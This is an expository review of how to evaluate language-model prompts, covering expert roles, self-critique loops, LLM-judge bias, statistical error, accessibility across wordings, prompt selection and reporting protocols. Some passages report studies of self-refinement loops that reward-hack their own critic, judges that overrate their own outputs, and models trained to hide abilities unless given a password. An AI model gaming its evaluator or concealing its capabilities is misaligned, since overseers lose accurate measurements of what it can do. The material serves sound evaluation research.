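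Unreliable judging could also inflate the +1.22. If the four models with the best answers ranked everything perfectly and the other four ranked at random, the bias would average +1.14 without any favoritism, because the random judges would rank their own poor answers too high and other models' good answers too low. Current models judge far better than that, so unreliable judging probably explains only part of the result.

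A judge's favoritism toward a particular model should mostly cancel out when one model writes both answers, as in a comparison with and without a role, unless the added instruction makes the text more like the judge's own. Revision may have this effect, because it tends to move a draft toward the model's usual style. A judge from the same family may then prefer the revision because its style is familiar.

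### Polishing papers without changing their content

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated peer review at a machine learning conference. LLM reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, and papers averaging at least 6 were acceptable. In one test, a model rewrote human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content and results the same. With 40% polishing, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, which closed about four-fifths of the gap to the acceptance threshold.

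This increase may be justified, because better wording can make a paper easier to understand. But the reviewers also preferred papers written entirely by a model. Li and colleagues matched 100 human papers with LLM-written papers on the same topics. To save money, the system that wrote the LLM papers predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Three LLM reviewers still scored these papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average. Length can't explain the preference, because the LLM papers were generally shorter.

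Human reviewers didn't share the LLM reviewers' preference for LLM-written papers. They compared 15 pairs without knowing who had written the papers, and chose the human paper in 17 judgments (56.7%) and the LLM paper in 10 (33.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also picked the pairs in which the LLM reviewers most strongly favored the LLM paper, where those reviewers were most likely to be wrong. The comparison casts doubt on large differences in the LLM reviewers' scores but doesn't show that people generally prefer the human papers.

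Some of the improvement in revised papers was real, because models that revised low-scoring papers using the LLM reviews addressed 81 of the 174 issues that editing the text could fix. The scores also rose, but papers selected for low scores would probably score a little higher in a second review even without changes.

### Scores that rise over rounds of revision

In a self-critique loop, a model's scores for its own work can drift further from the truth with each round. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues had models translate, score their translations and revise them for ten rounds. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 meant no errors. They defined a model's self-bias as the average of its own score minus the true score.

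A human rater checked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each model at the start and the end. Self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations became more fluent according to an automatic measure, but their human scores did not measurably improve. Only one person rated them, though a separate automatic measure of quality also showed no improvement.

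In one case, the original sentence was about mice that had been diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 got this backwards, writing that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this draft −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", among other things, but kept the central mistake. It then gave the result a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

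The bias can grow even if the model's tendency to overrate its own work stays the same. The loop accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score, and a revision can score higher either because it is better or because the model has overrated it. Repeating this selection makes the surviving draft more likely to be overrated. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern without any revision. When LLaMA2-7B chose the translation it scored highest from several independent ones, its bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

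Style also affects the scores. GPT-4 and Gemini at first underrated another system's translations, but overrated them after paraphrasing them, even though the paraphrases were less accurate. Larger Llama models showed less self-bias. Accurate outside feedback reduced it in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and their translations improved.

### When a loop learns to please its critic

A self-critique loop uses the critic's comments to decide what to change, so it can satisfy the critic's mistaken preferences as well as the sound ones. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested for it using 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, GPT-3.5 scored each essay, gave feedback and rewrote it. Three people also scored each version with the same criteria, without seeing the other versions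 of that essay.

The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the following rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which leveled off and then fell in the last round. Both the judge's and the human scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising, but the human scores for depth, detail and style leveled off after one round or eventually fell.

Using the same model as author and judge wasn't enough to cause this gap. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay separately, without the conversation that had produced it, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. The gap may therefore depend on their shared history, though with only 23 essays in each condition, the study could have missed a smaller gap. The problem was milder with GPT-4,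 whose later essays did improve according to people.

But even a judge that hasn't seen the conversation can overrate outputs when its own scores are used to select them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then judge them without seeing any tests. Choosing the highest-rated of the 16 instead of a single program widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of chosen programs that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

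Zhou also trained a model on its own judgments of its answers to school math problems. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Using a judge from a different company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. After the training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%.

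These gaps are unusually large because Zhou suppressed step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When a model could reason normally and got about 84% of the problems right, the gap after training was only about 9 points.

In math, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute and check, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and it has no obvious equivalent for essays, which have no single answer.

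People can also tune a prompt to the judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that made a model use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. A role that calls for professional vocabulary could raise scores in the same way if the judge treats that vocabulary as a sign of expertise.

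Some judges are too inconsistent to guide a self-critique loop. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a Gemini model convert pictures of tables into web code and revise the result seven times using its own scores and lists of errors. A program rated how closely each version matched the correct table, from 0 to 1. For 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and nearly twice as many tables got worse as got better. For a more varied set of 272 tables, the average didn't change significantly.

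The loop had produced some better versions, but the judge couldn't reliably find them. It gave tied scores to 37.5% to 49.1% of pairs of different versions, depending on the dataset. Choosing the highest-scoring version recovered at most 28% of the possible improvement on the varied tables. On the financial tables, choosing this way gave worse results than keeping the first draft. An evaluator who trusted this judge could therefore miss real gains and losses in quality.

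### When scoring makes prompts look unreliable

Rigid scoring can also make quality appear to drop when it hasn't. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 wordings of the instructions for each set. Conventional scoring either compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options or used fixed rules to find its written answer and match it to the correct one. The alternative was an LLM judge that had the correct answer and decided whether the model's answer meant the same thing.

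Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt's wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

The wording also affected which models appeared best. The table shows how similar the rankings were across wordings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For each test, both columns cover the same models.

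| Test | Conventional scoring | LLM judge with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the conventional method worked just as well because the program could recognize different ways of writing the same expression. So the problem comes from poor matching rather than from using a program.

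Two of the largest reported effects of roles, Llama's below-chance score in the social sciences and Gemma3-12B's 44-point gain in algebra, were measured with rigid scoring. Hua and colleagues didn't test roles, but they showed that rigid scoring can produce differences just as large, so both effects look more doubtful.

Some prompt sensitivity remains after better scoring. The rankings on GPQA Diamond were only moderately consistent, with a correlation of 0.50. When people checked a sample of answers from one model on each test, all 12 wordings led to the same verdict on only 52% of the GPQA questions, and on 73% of the questions from all six tests. Even a little instability in each wording can produce this much disagreement. If each wording independently changed the result on 5% of questions, all 12 would agree on only about 54%. Average accuracy could stay the same, because some wordings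 would get right the questions that others got wrong.

These changes matter when each answer affects a particular person. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) had models classify information from medical records, such as a patient's type of multiple sclerosis. Some labels changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompt, and higher accuracy didn't guarantee greater stability. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could miss these label changes.

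The LLM judge in Hua and colleagues' experiments had the correct answer and only had to recognize it in different words, so its success doesn't show that LLM judges can be trusted with essays. Scoring against a single reference can also be too rigid when there are many good answers. *From Harm to Help* (2025) warns that it can penalize correct revisions that use different wording or a different approach.

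A strict check is still right when it measures exactly what the user asked for, such as a ban on commas. Better matching therefore wouldn't remove the drop in instruction following that Ji and colleagues found when they gave models roles.

### Extra attempts

Researchers often compare a self-critique loop, which calls the model several times, with a single answer, and this gives the loop an unfair advantage. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making model-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Few studies gave the methods they compared equal computation. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve, so most could have missed a trade-off.

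Kadam then tested ten techniques on four models, allowing each technique the same number of model calls (4, 8 or 16). The comparison method, best-of-n, had the model write several programs independently and kept the highest-ranked one. The ranking relied heavily on a static analyzer, a program that looks for likely problems in code without running it. On measures the ranking didn't use, best-of-n matched or beat self-refinement, planning, a separate reviewer and other approaches in 13 to 16 of every 16 comparisons.

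A larger test tried 66 techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 improved the quality they targeted over a single answer. Only one was clearly better than best-of-n, and 22 were clearly worse than it. Chance alone would typically produce one or two clear wins in 66 comparisons, so there is little evidence that even that one technique was better.

Best-of-n used information from the analyzer that an unaided loop lacks, so its advantage may not come only from fairer budgets. But Huang and colleagues also found that debate among copies of a model did worse than a simple vote on the same budget, with no analyzer involved.

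Kadam also tested a loop in which the model revised its code using the analyzer's warnings. The loop reduced warnings more than best-of-n did, so it would count as a success by that measure alone, but an LLM judge rated its code lower on all four models.

### A three-point difference on 100 questions

Even with an unbiased score and equal budgets, a small difference may be chance. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with the baseline prompt and 63 with a role. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is

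√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points for the baseline score alone. If each prompt had its own set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 6.9 points, more than twice the 3-point gain.

A paired comparison is more precise because questions with the same result under both prompts don't affect the difference. Suppose the role corrects five wrong answers and spoils two right ones. With *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is

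√(corrected + spoiled − (corrected − spoiled)² / *n*) / *n*

which here is about 2.6 points. That is much better than 6.9, but still nearly as large as the gain itself. As a rough rule, a difference should be at least twice its standard error before anyone takes it seriously.

The table shows what happens with ten times as many questions at the same rates, where adding the role corrects 50 wrong answers and makes 20 right answers wrong.

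| | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the role | 3 points | 3 points |
| Standard error, separate questions | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error, same questions | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |

With 1,000 questions, the paired comparison gives clear evidence of a gain, while the unpaired one still doesn't. Pairing helps less the more often the two prompts give different results. If adding the role corrected 200 answers and made 170 correct ones wrong, the gain would still be 3 points, but the paired standard error would be 1.9 points and the evidence would be weak.

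Adding more questions to a test doesn't reduce the judge's bias. If a judge gives every longer answer an extra 0.2 points, a larger test will only measure that 0.2 more precisely.

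## How should evaluators choose and report prompts?

Evaluators need the best prompt they can find if they want to measure the most a model can do, and prompts like the ones users write if they want to measure what users get. In either case, they should choose prompts using one set of tasks, report results on another, and describe the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Many published evaluations leave out basic details, such as the date of the test.

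### Matching the prompt to the purpose

| Question | Prompts to use | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| What could a skilled, determined user get from the model? | The best prompt and tools found for that model | The final score, with the effort and computation spent |
| What do ordinary users get? | A sample of the wordings users write, with roles only as often as users add them | The average, and how often every wording works |
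| Does a role or a self-critique loop help? | The same prompt with and without it | The average paired difference |
| Which model is better? | One shared prompt, then each model's own best prompt | Both comparisons |

The last row has two comparisons because a shared prompt can favor one of the models. Wei and colleagues, for example, found that examples with reasoning helped every Qwen3.5 model and hurt GPT-3.5. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends always scoring every model with the same criteria and judges. But how far evaluators standardize the prompts depends on what they want to learn, because a model's results with a prompt that doesn't suit it are weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

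For a test of everyday performance, the same guidance recommends prompts and tasks that resemble real use. A company testing its customer service chatbot should therefore keep the chatbot's actual system prompt, including any role, and vary the customer messages. If the testers reword the customers' questions until the chatbot does well, the score no longer reflects the quality of the answers customers get.

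### When a weak prompt hides a dangerous ability

Governments and AI companies test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or other serious crime. A low score in such a test may persuade them that a model is safe to release. But a criminal can keep trying other prompts, so the risk depends on the best prompt anyone finds. Apart from chance,

score with the tester's prompt ≤ score with the best possible prompt

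An unhelpful role or loop widens this gap. A mismatched expert role made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse some questions, and a model that revises its answers unaided can replace right ones with wrong ones. In the bioinformatics test by Kassis, a long expert profile cut the share of problems solved from 57% to 47%. If a company added safeguards to any model that reached 50%, the profile alone would have put this model below the threshold.

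The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. METR (2024), an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, recommended at least basic fine-tuning (further training) for following instructions and using tools. It also recommended giving the model a command line, room to reason step by step and a way to manage long tasks. METR called these guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

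A scaffold is software and instructions, like these, built around a model to help it with a task. It may also include a planning step, or several copies of the model that criticize one another. A scaffold can look thorough and still get worse performance from the model than a simpler method, as a third of the coding techniques in Kadam's largest test did.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about the Institute's testing, points out that a pass rate alone also doesn't show whether engineers could get the model to solve more tasks. The history of the attempts is better evidence. If testers spend a month improving a scaffold and the score rises from 31% to 44% in the last week, more work would probably raise it further. If ten quite different approaches all end between 43% and 44%, the limit is more likely to be in the model, although all ten could have missed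 the same improvement.

Transcripts of failed attempts also help explain why a model failed. A model that refused, misread the instructions or ran out of time might succeed with a better set-up, while one that tried a sensible approach but got the chemistry wrong may lack the knowledge.

Prompting does not always reveal a model's abilities. *The Elicitation Game* tested models trained to hide abilities unless given a password. Prompts recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered code writing in the models with the more robust password lock.

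*When does capability elicitation bound risk* distinguishes between estimating what a human adversary could get from a model and estimating whether ordinary inputs could unlock dangerous behavior by accident. Testers search for the strongest attack to estimate the adversary's reach, but they also need a wide range of ordinary inputs to estimate the accidental risk, because nobody chooses those inputs to produce the behavior.

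### Accessibility

A single wording per question, which is what most tests use, can't show how performance varies across ordinary inputs. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, propose measuring each question's accessibility, *A*, the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen wording with the same meaning. They estimate it as

*A* = wordings answered correctly / wordings tried

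The average of *A* over all questions is the expected score on a random question in a random wording. But two models with the same average can behave very differently when someone tries several wordings.

If a model succeeds on a share *A* of the wordings, it fails on each randomly chosen wording with probability 1 − *A*, and on all of *k* wordings with probability (1 − *A*)*ᵏ*. The chance that at least one wording works is therefore

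Access@*k* = average over questions of 1 − (1 − *A*)*ᵏ*

and the chance that every one of them works is

Reliable@*k* = average over questions of *Aᵏ*

If model X succeeds on half of the wordings of every question, and model Y succeeds on every wording of half the questions and on no wording of the rest, both have an average accessibility of 50%.

| Wordings tried | X: at least one works | Y: at least one works | X: all work | Y: all work |
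|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 3% | 50% |

With five wordings, model X has a 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 chance of succeeding on at least one and a 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 chance of succeeding on all of them. A programmer who can run tests and ask again would prefer X, which almost always produces a working program within five tries. A company that sends answers straight to customers would prefer Y, because customers who ask the same question in different words will get answers of the same quality. For a dangerous-capability test, X is more worrying, since an attacker needs only one success.

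In practice, evaluators have only a few wordings per question, which makes the second formula slightly tricky to use. If a model answers seven of ten wordings correctly, putting 0.7 into the formula gives a 17% chance of five successes in a row. That is too high on average, because raising an uncertain estimate to the fifth power exaggerates the high values more than the low ones. Faghih and colleagues instead calculate the chance that five different wordings drawn from those ten would all be among the seven successes:

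(7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ≈ 8%

### How much the wording matters

Faghih and colleagues measured accessibility on six tests, with 18 to 21 models on each. A small OpenAI model rewrote the questions, and other models rejected rewrites that changed the meaning. People who checked 1,072 pairs of wordings agreed with the automatic verdicts about 97% of the time. The final sets had a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question, depending on the test.

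The table gives the result for the median model in each column.

| Test | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
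| GSM8K (school math) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

On school math, the median model correctly answered every wording of only 78% of the questions, so a model that scores 94% may be less dependable than it looks. These gaps would widen if the researchers tried more wordings, because each new wording gives a model another chance to fail a question or to get it right for the first time.

Some of the variation would occur even without rewording. To measure how much, Faghih and colleagues had four models answer questions from three of the tests in seven wordings, five times each. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two wordings disagreed more often than two runs of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B's verdicts differed in 6.6% of repeated runs and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. Repeating one prompt therefore makes a model look more reliable than users will find it, and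 understates what it can do for someone willing to rephrase.

Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by no more than 2 percentage points, 62 (53%) switched order depending on whether a model had to succeed on all five wordings or at least one. The largest reversal was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other. Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one was enough.

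The 53% is less dramatic than it sounds, because frequent reversals among near-ties partly follow from the arithmetic. For two wordings, the two measures always add up to twice the average, as in the second row of the example above (75 + 25 = 50 + 50). If two models have the same average, a lead on one measure therefore requires an equal deficit on the other. The size of the reversals matters more than their number. Both differences exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs, and 8 of these were statistically significant in both directions. An evaluator choosing between two close models should check for a reversal but shouldn't expect a large one.

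Two wordings can be enough to detect the problem without extra computation. On every test except the smallest, which had 106 questions, running two wordings of half the questions gave an estimate of average accessibility about as precise as the usual accuracy score from the same number of questions. The share of questions on which both wordings succeed, or at least one does, was harder to estimate and required a full set of about 600 questions.

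### Applying accessibility to roles and essays

Faghih and colleagues kept the system prompt and task instructions the same and varied only the wording of the question. A role adds an instruction, so it doesn't count as another wording. To apply the framework to roles, an evaluator would compare each question's accessibility with and without the role. A role might leave the average unchanged but make the model succeed on more questions less consistently, or on fewer questions more consistently.

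One of their smaller experiments suggests that this is worth checking. When they asked 21 models to think step by step on TruthfulQA, average accuracy hardly moved, from 44.4% to 45.1%, but 21% of the questions became more accessible and 20% became less so. Part of this is random variation, because accessibility changed on 6% to 12% of the questions when they simply reran four model set-ups on school math. The rest resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that roles spoiled nearly as many algebra answers as they corrected.

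An essay or a piece of advice also needs a pass mark, because the formulas count successes and failures. The choice of mark can change the result. If five wordings of a request produce answers that score 3.6, 3.8, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5, accessibility is 100% with a pass mark of 3.5 and 40% with a pass mark of 4. Evaluators should set the mark before they see any scores, and base it on something a reader would care about, such as whether medical advice mentions every warning sign that calls for an ambulance. They can also publish the raw scores so that others can try a different mark.

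Rewording an open-ended request without changing what it asks for is also harder. "Explain how to bleed a radiator" and "How do I bleed a radiator?" seem equivalent, but the second might reasonably get a shorter answer. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their own wordings only approximate how real users phrase questions. For a product already in use, a sample of users' actual requests would be a better source of wordings, if the users have agreed to it.

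### The problem with picking the best prompt

Trying several prompts and reporting the highest score makes a model look better than it is. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 64.6%. With 50 such prompts, it will average about 66.7%. On new questions, the top-scoring prompt will average 60%.

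*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) shows how the choice of prompt can affect a public ranking of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it. People who submit a model to the leaderboard can also choose its prompts. The researchers tested six models with about 40 reasonable prompts on each of 11 datasets.

The model bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six models could come first when it used its best prompts and the others used their worst. The second case is an upper limit, since nobody who submits a single model controls the competitors' prompts. But it could happen in a company's own announcement, where one team chooses every prompt in the comparison.

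Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call selectively reporting a favorable prompt "prompt hacking." They stress that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development. Most of the models they studied had published scores above their median across the prompts tested, but the default prompts for the BGE models gave unusually low scores on several tasks. The models in the study were small and didn't write text, so the effect on chat models may be larger or smaller.

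The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another. The International Network calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand and reading the answers
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings
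- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which nobody looks at until the choices are final

These percentages are only a starting point, and on a small test they leave very few questions for the final score. A quarter of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond is about 50, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for a model that gets 60% right. An evaluator with so few questions would do better to compare only two or three prompts, which need less tuning, and keep more questions for the final score. The evaluator could also choose a prompt on each half of the questions and score it on the other half. Every question then counts toward the result, which measures how well the method of choosing prompts works, even if the two halves favor different ones.

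For essays and advice, evaluators also need to settle the scoring criteria before they read the final answers. They often refine a checklist after reading some early answers, and the guidance allows this. If they refine it on the final answers, they may reward whatever their favorite prompt happens to produce.

Tuning can also make a prompt worse. Faghih and colleagues applied two automatic optimizers, programs that rewrite prompts to raise their scores, to five models. Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.7% on TruthfulQA but fell from 92.2% to 89.6% on school math. Evaluators should therefore keep the original prompt in the final comparison.

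### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute developed its elicitation protocol because methods were inconsistent and often didn't transfer from one model or task to another. Its science of evaluations team spent two months standardizing how the Institute's researchers run elicitation experiments, and produced a checklist with three aims.

The first is scientific rigor. Before a full experiment, researchers establish a suitable baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot. They also check that information from the test tasks hasn't leaked into the tuning, and allow for differences between the tuning and test tasks.

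The researchers' second aim is to share what they learn. They use common formats and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. This would be valuable outside the Institute too. If ten teams try an expert role and only the two that saw a gain report it, readers will think that roles work.

The last part covers elicitation. Researchers look for "egregious failures", such as a model that can't use one of its tools, and fix them before drawing conclusions. They make sure the model has appropriate tools and try every prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. The Institute admits that some of these steps depend on intuition, and treats those steps as norms that will change with experience.

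Elicitation experiments also help the Institute relate a model's abilities to the skills, knowledge and resources of different malicious users. A criminal with little money or expertise may use only a simple prompt, while a well-funded group could build a scaffold with many copies of a model. Testing at several levels of effort would show how much skill someone needs before the model becomes dangerous.

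The Institute's summary includes no evidence that teams using the checklist measure capabilities more accurately than teams without it. The items are still sensible because they follow ordinary principles of experimental design. But completing the checklist can't prove that testers have found the best prompt.

### What published evaluations leave out

Papers that evaluate language models often omit the details needed to judge how well researchers elicited a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) audited 18,574 such papers in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. A language model extracted the information from the papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor checked samples of its work.

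Of the papers with analyzable full text, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Among those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A reader could easily mistake a result from one small model with reasoning off for a limit of AI in general.

The audit also found that papers tend to test outdated models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading model at the time of the evaluation. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The exact figure is uncertain because most papers didn't give an evaluation date, and Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was six months before publication. Among the 746 papers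 that gave a date and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, but those papers may have been more careful in general, including in their choice of model.

Neither figure shows that the papers' conclusions were wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the evaluations. A newer model with a better prompt might fail in the same way, but their audit shows that readers often can't tell whether it would.

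Researchers often don't report their exact prompts. In a review cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, Ko and colleagues examined 159 papers on language models in leading medical journals. Nearly all (96.9%) named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% addressed the randomness of the answers. Without the exact prompt, another team can't check whether a role or a stray instruction affected the result.

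Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers details that existing medical reporting standards tend to leave out, such as the exact model version, date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold, prompting strategy and sampling settings. An author could write down most of these in a few minutes. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure.

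Developers' reports also have gaps. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards (the reports companies publish with new models), including those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They found very limited information about why developers chose particular tests and whether they ran others without reporting them. They didn't examine whether the cards give results for several prompts, so it's unclear how common that is. Without such results, a reader can't tell whether a score came from a typical prompt or the best of fifty.

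Averaging over repeated runs of one prompt reduces the effect of random sampling, but it can't show how the score would change with another prompt. For example, one published coding score for Claude Opus 4.6, 80.8%, is Anthropic's average over 25 trials, according to Gringras and Salahshoor.

### Registering the plan in advance

Carro and colleagues propose PREP-Eval, a protocol for planning and reporting evaluations. It has six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analyzing the data and drawing conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. They can keep the plan private at first. In the final report, they explain every departure from it.

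Registration would help with roles and self-critique because there are many ways to find a gain. An evaluator who tries four roles and scores six qualities makes 24 comparisons. Even if no role has any effect, about one comparison will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A registered plan shows whether the evaluator set out to measure, for example, the effect of a lawyer role on accuracy, or noticed it afterward among the 24 results.

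Evaluators can still change a plan after registering it. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their own audit and planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers, but switched to a version of DeepSeek V4 that cost about 7% as much. They listed the switch among their deviations, so readers can judge whether it matters.

Carro and colleagues say their protocol suits evaluations that will serve as evidence, such as audits and high-stakes decisions. They consider it a poor fit for exploratory work, very tight deadlines and routine tests with settled methods. The protocol also requires more documentation. Someone choosing a prompt for a personal project doesn't need the protocol, but a company that plans to advertise the result probably does.

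Official standards are still being developed. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026 and noted that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on that draft.

### A procedure for open-ended tasks

Most of this advice comes from tests with right and wrong answers, but it also applies to open-ended work with a few additions. Suppose an advice service for tenants wants to know whether to add the role instruction "You are an experienced housing lawyer", a self-critique loop, or both. The following procedure would give it a trustworthy answer.

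1. **Write down the purpose and the plan.** The service wants to know what tenants will get, so it collects a varied sample of real questions and sets some aside for the final test. It decides in advance which qualities matter and what would count as a failure, such as a missed legal deadline.

2. **Start with a good plain prompt.** This should include every requirement that the role or the critique would bring in. If the critique will check for deadlines, the plain prompt should ask for deadlines too. Otherwise, the loop may win only because it describes the task better, as it did in the concept-writing task that Huang and colleagues repeated.

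3. **Change one thing at a time.** The service needs four versions: plain, with the role, with the loop, and with both. A fifth version that asks directly for exceptions and common mistakes would show whether the role does anything that a plain request can't. Each question goes to every version, in at least two wordings.

4. **Give every version the same budget.** The loop's fair competitor is several independent drafts with the same total amount of text, from which a judge picks one. The judge that picks the draft shouldn't also give the final scores, since it would favor its own choices. If the loop gets tools or documents, the other versions need them as well.

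5. **Score several qualities and report them separately.** A program can check length and format. Depth, clarity, correctness and unsupported claims need separate scores, because a single average can hide a trade-off between them. The service should also record refusals, technical errors, cost and waiting time.

6. **Have people check a sample without knowing which version they are reading.** LLM judges have biases that could favor a role or a revision. The service should remove giveaways such as "As a housing lawyer", shuffle the order and have someone who knows housing law check the facts. If the people and the judge disagree about which version is better, the judge's scores for the remaining answers aren't a safe basis for the decision.

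7. **Run the final comparison once, on the questions set aside.** The report should include the full text of every prompt, the model version, the date, the settings, the number of runs and the prompts that didn't work. It should give the paired difference for each quality with its margin of error.

The number of questions depends on how small a difference the service cares about. For a paired comparison, a common approximation is

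*n* ≈ (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences between questions. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d* at the usual 5% level. If *s* is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the service needs about 125 questions to detect a difference of 0.2, and about 500 to detect a difference of 0.1. A pilot on the tuning questions can provide an estimate of *s*. If the service can afford only 30 questions, it can detect a difference of about 0.4 and should treat anything smaller as unresolved.

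The service should repeat the final comparison whenever it changes models. The AI Security Institute considers repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities and safeguards, and the same applies to prompts, because a role that added useful depth to one model's advice may add only length to the next one's. Every retest should include the plain prompt, so that the service notices when it can delete an instruction. Each retest also needs some new questions, because questions that have already influenced the choice of prompt have become part of the tuning set.
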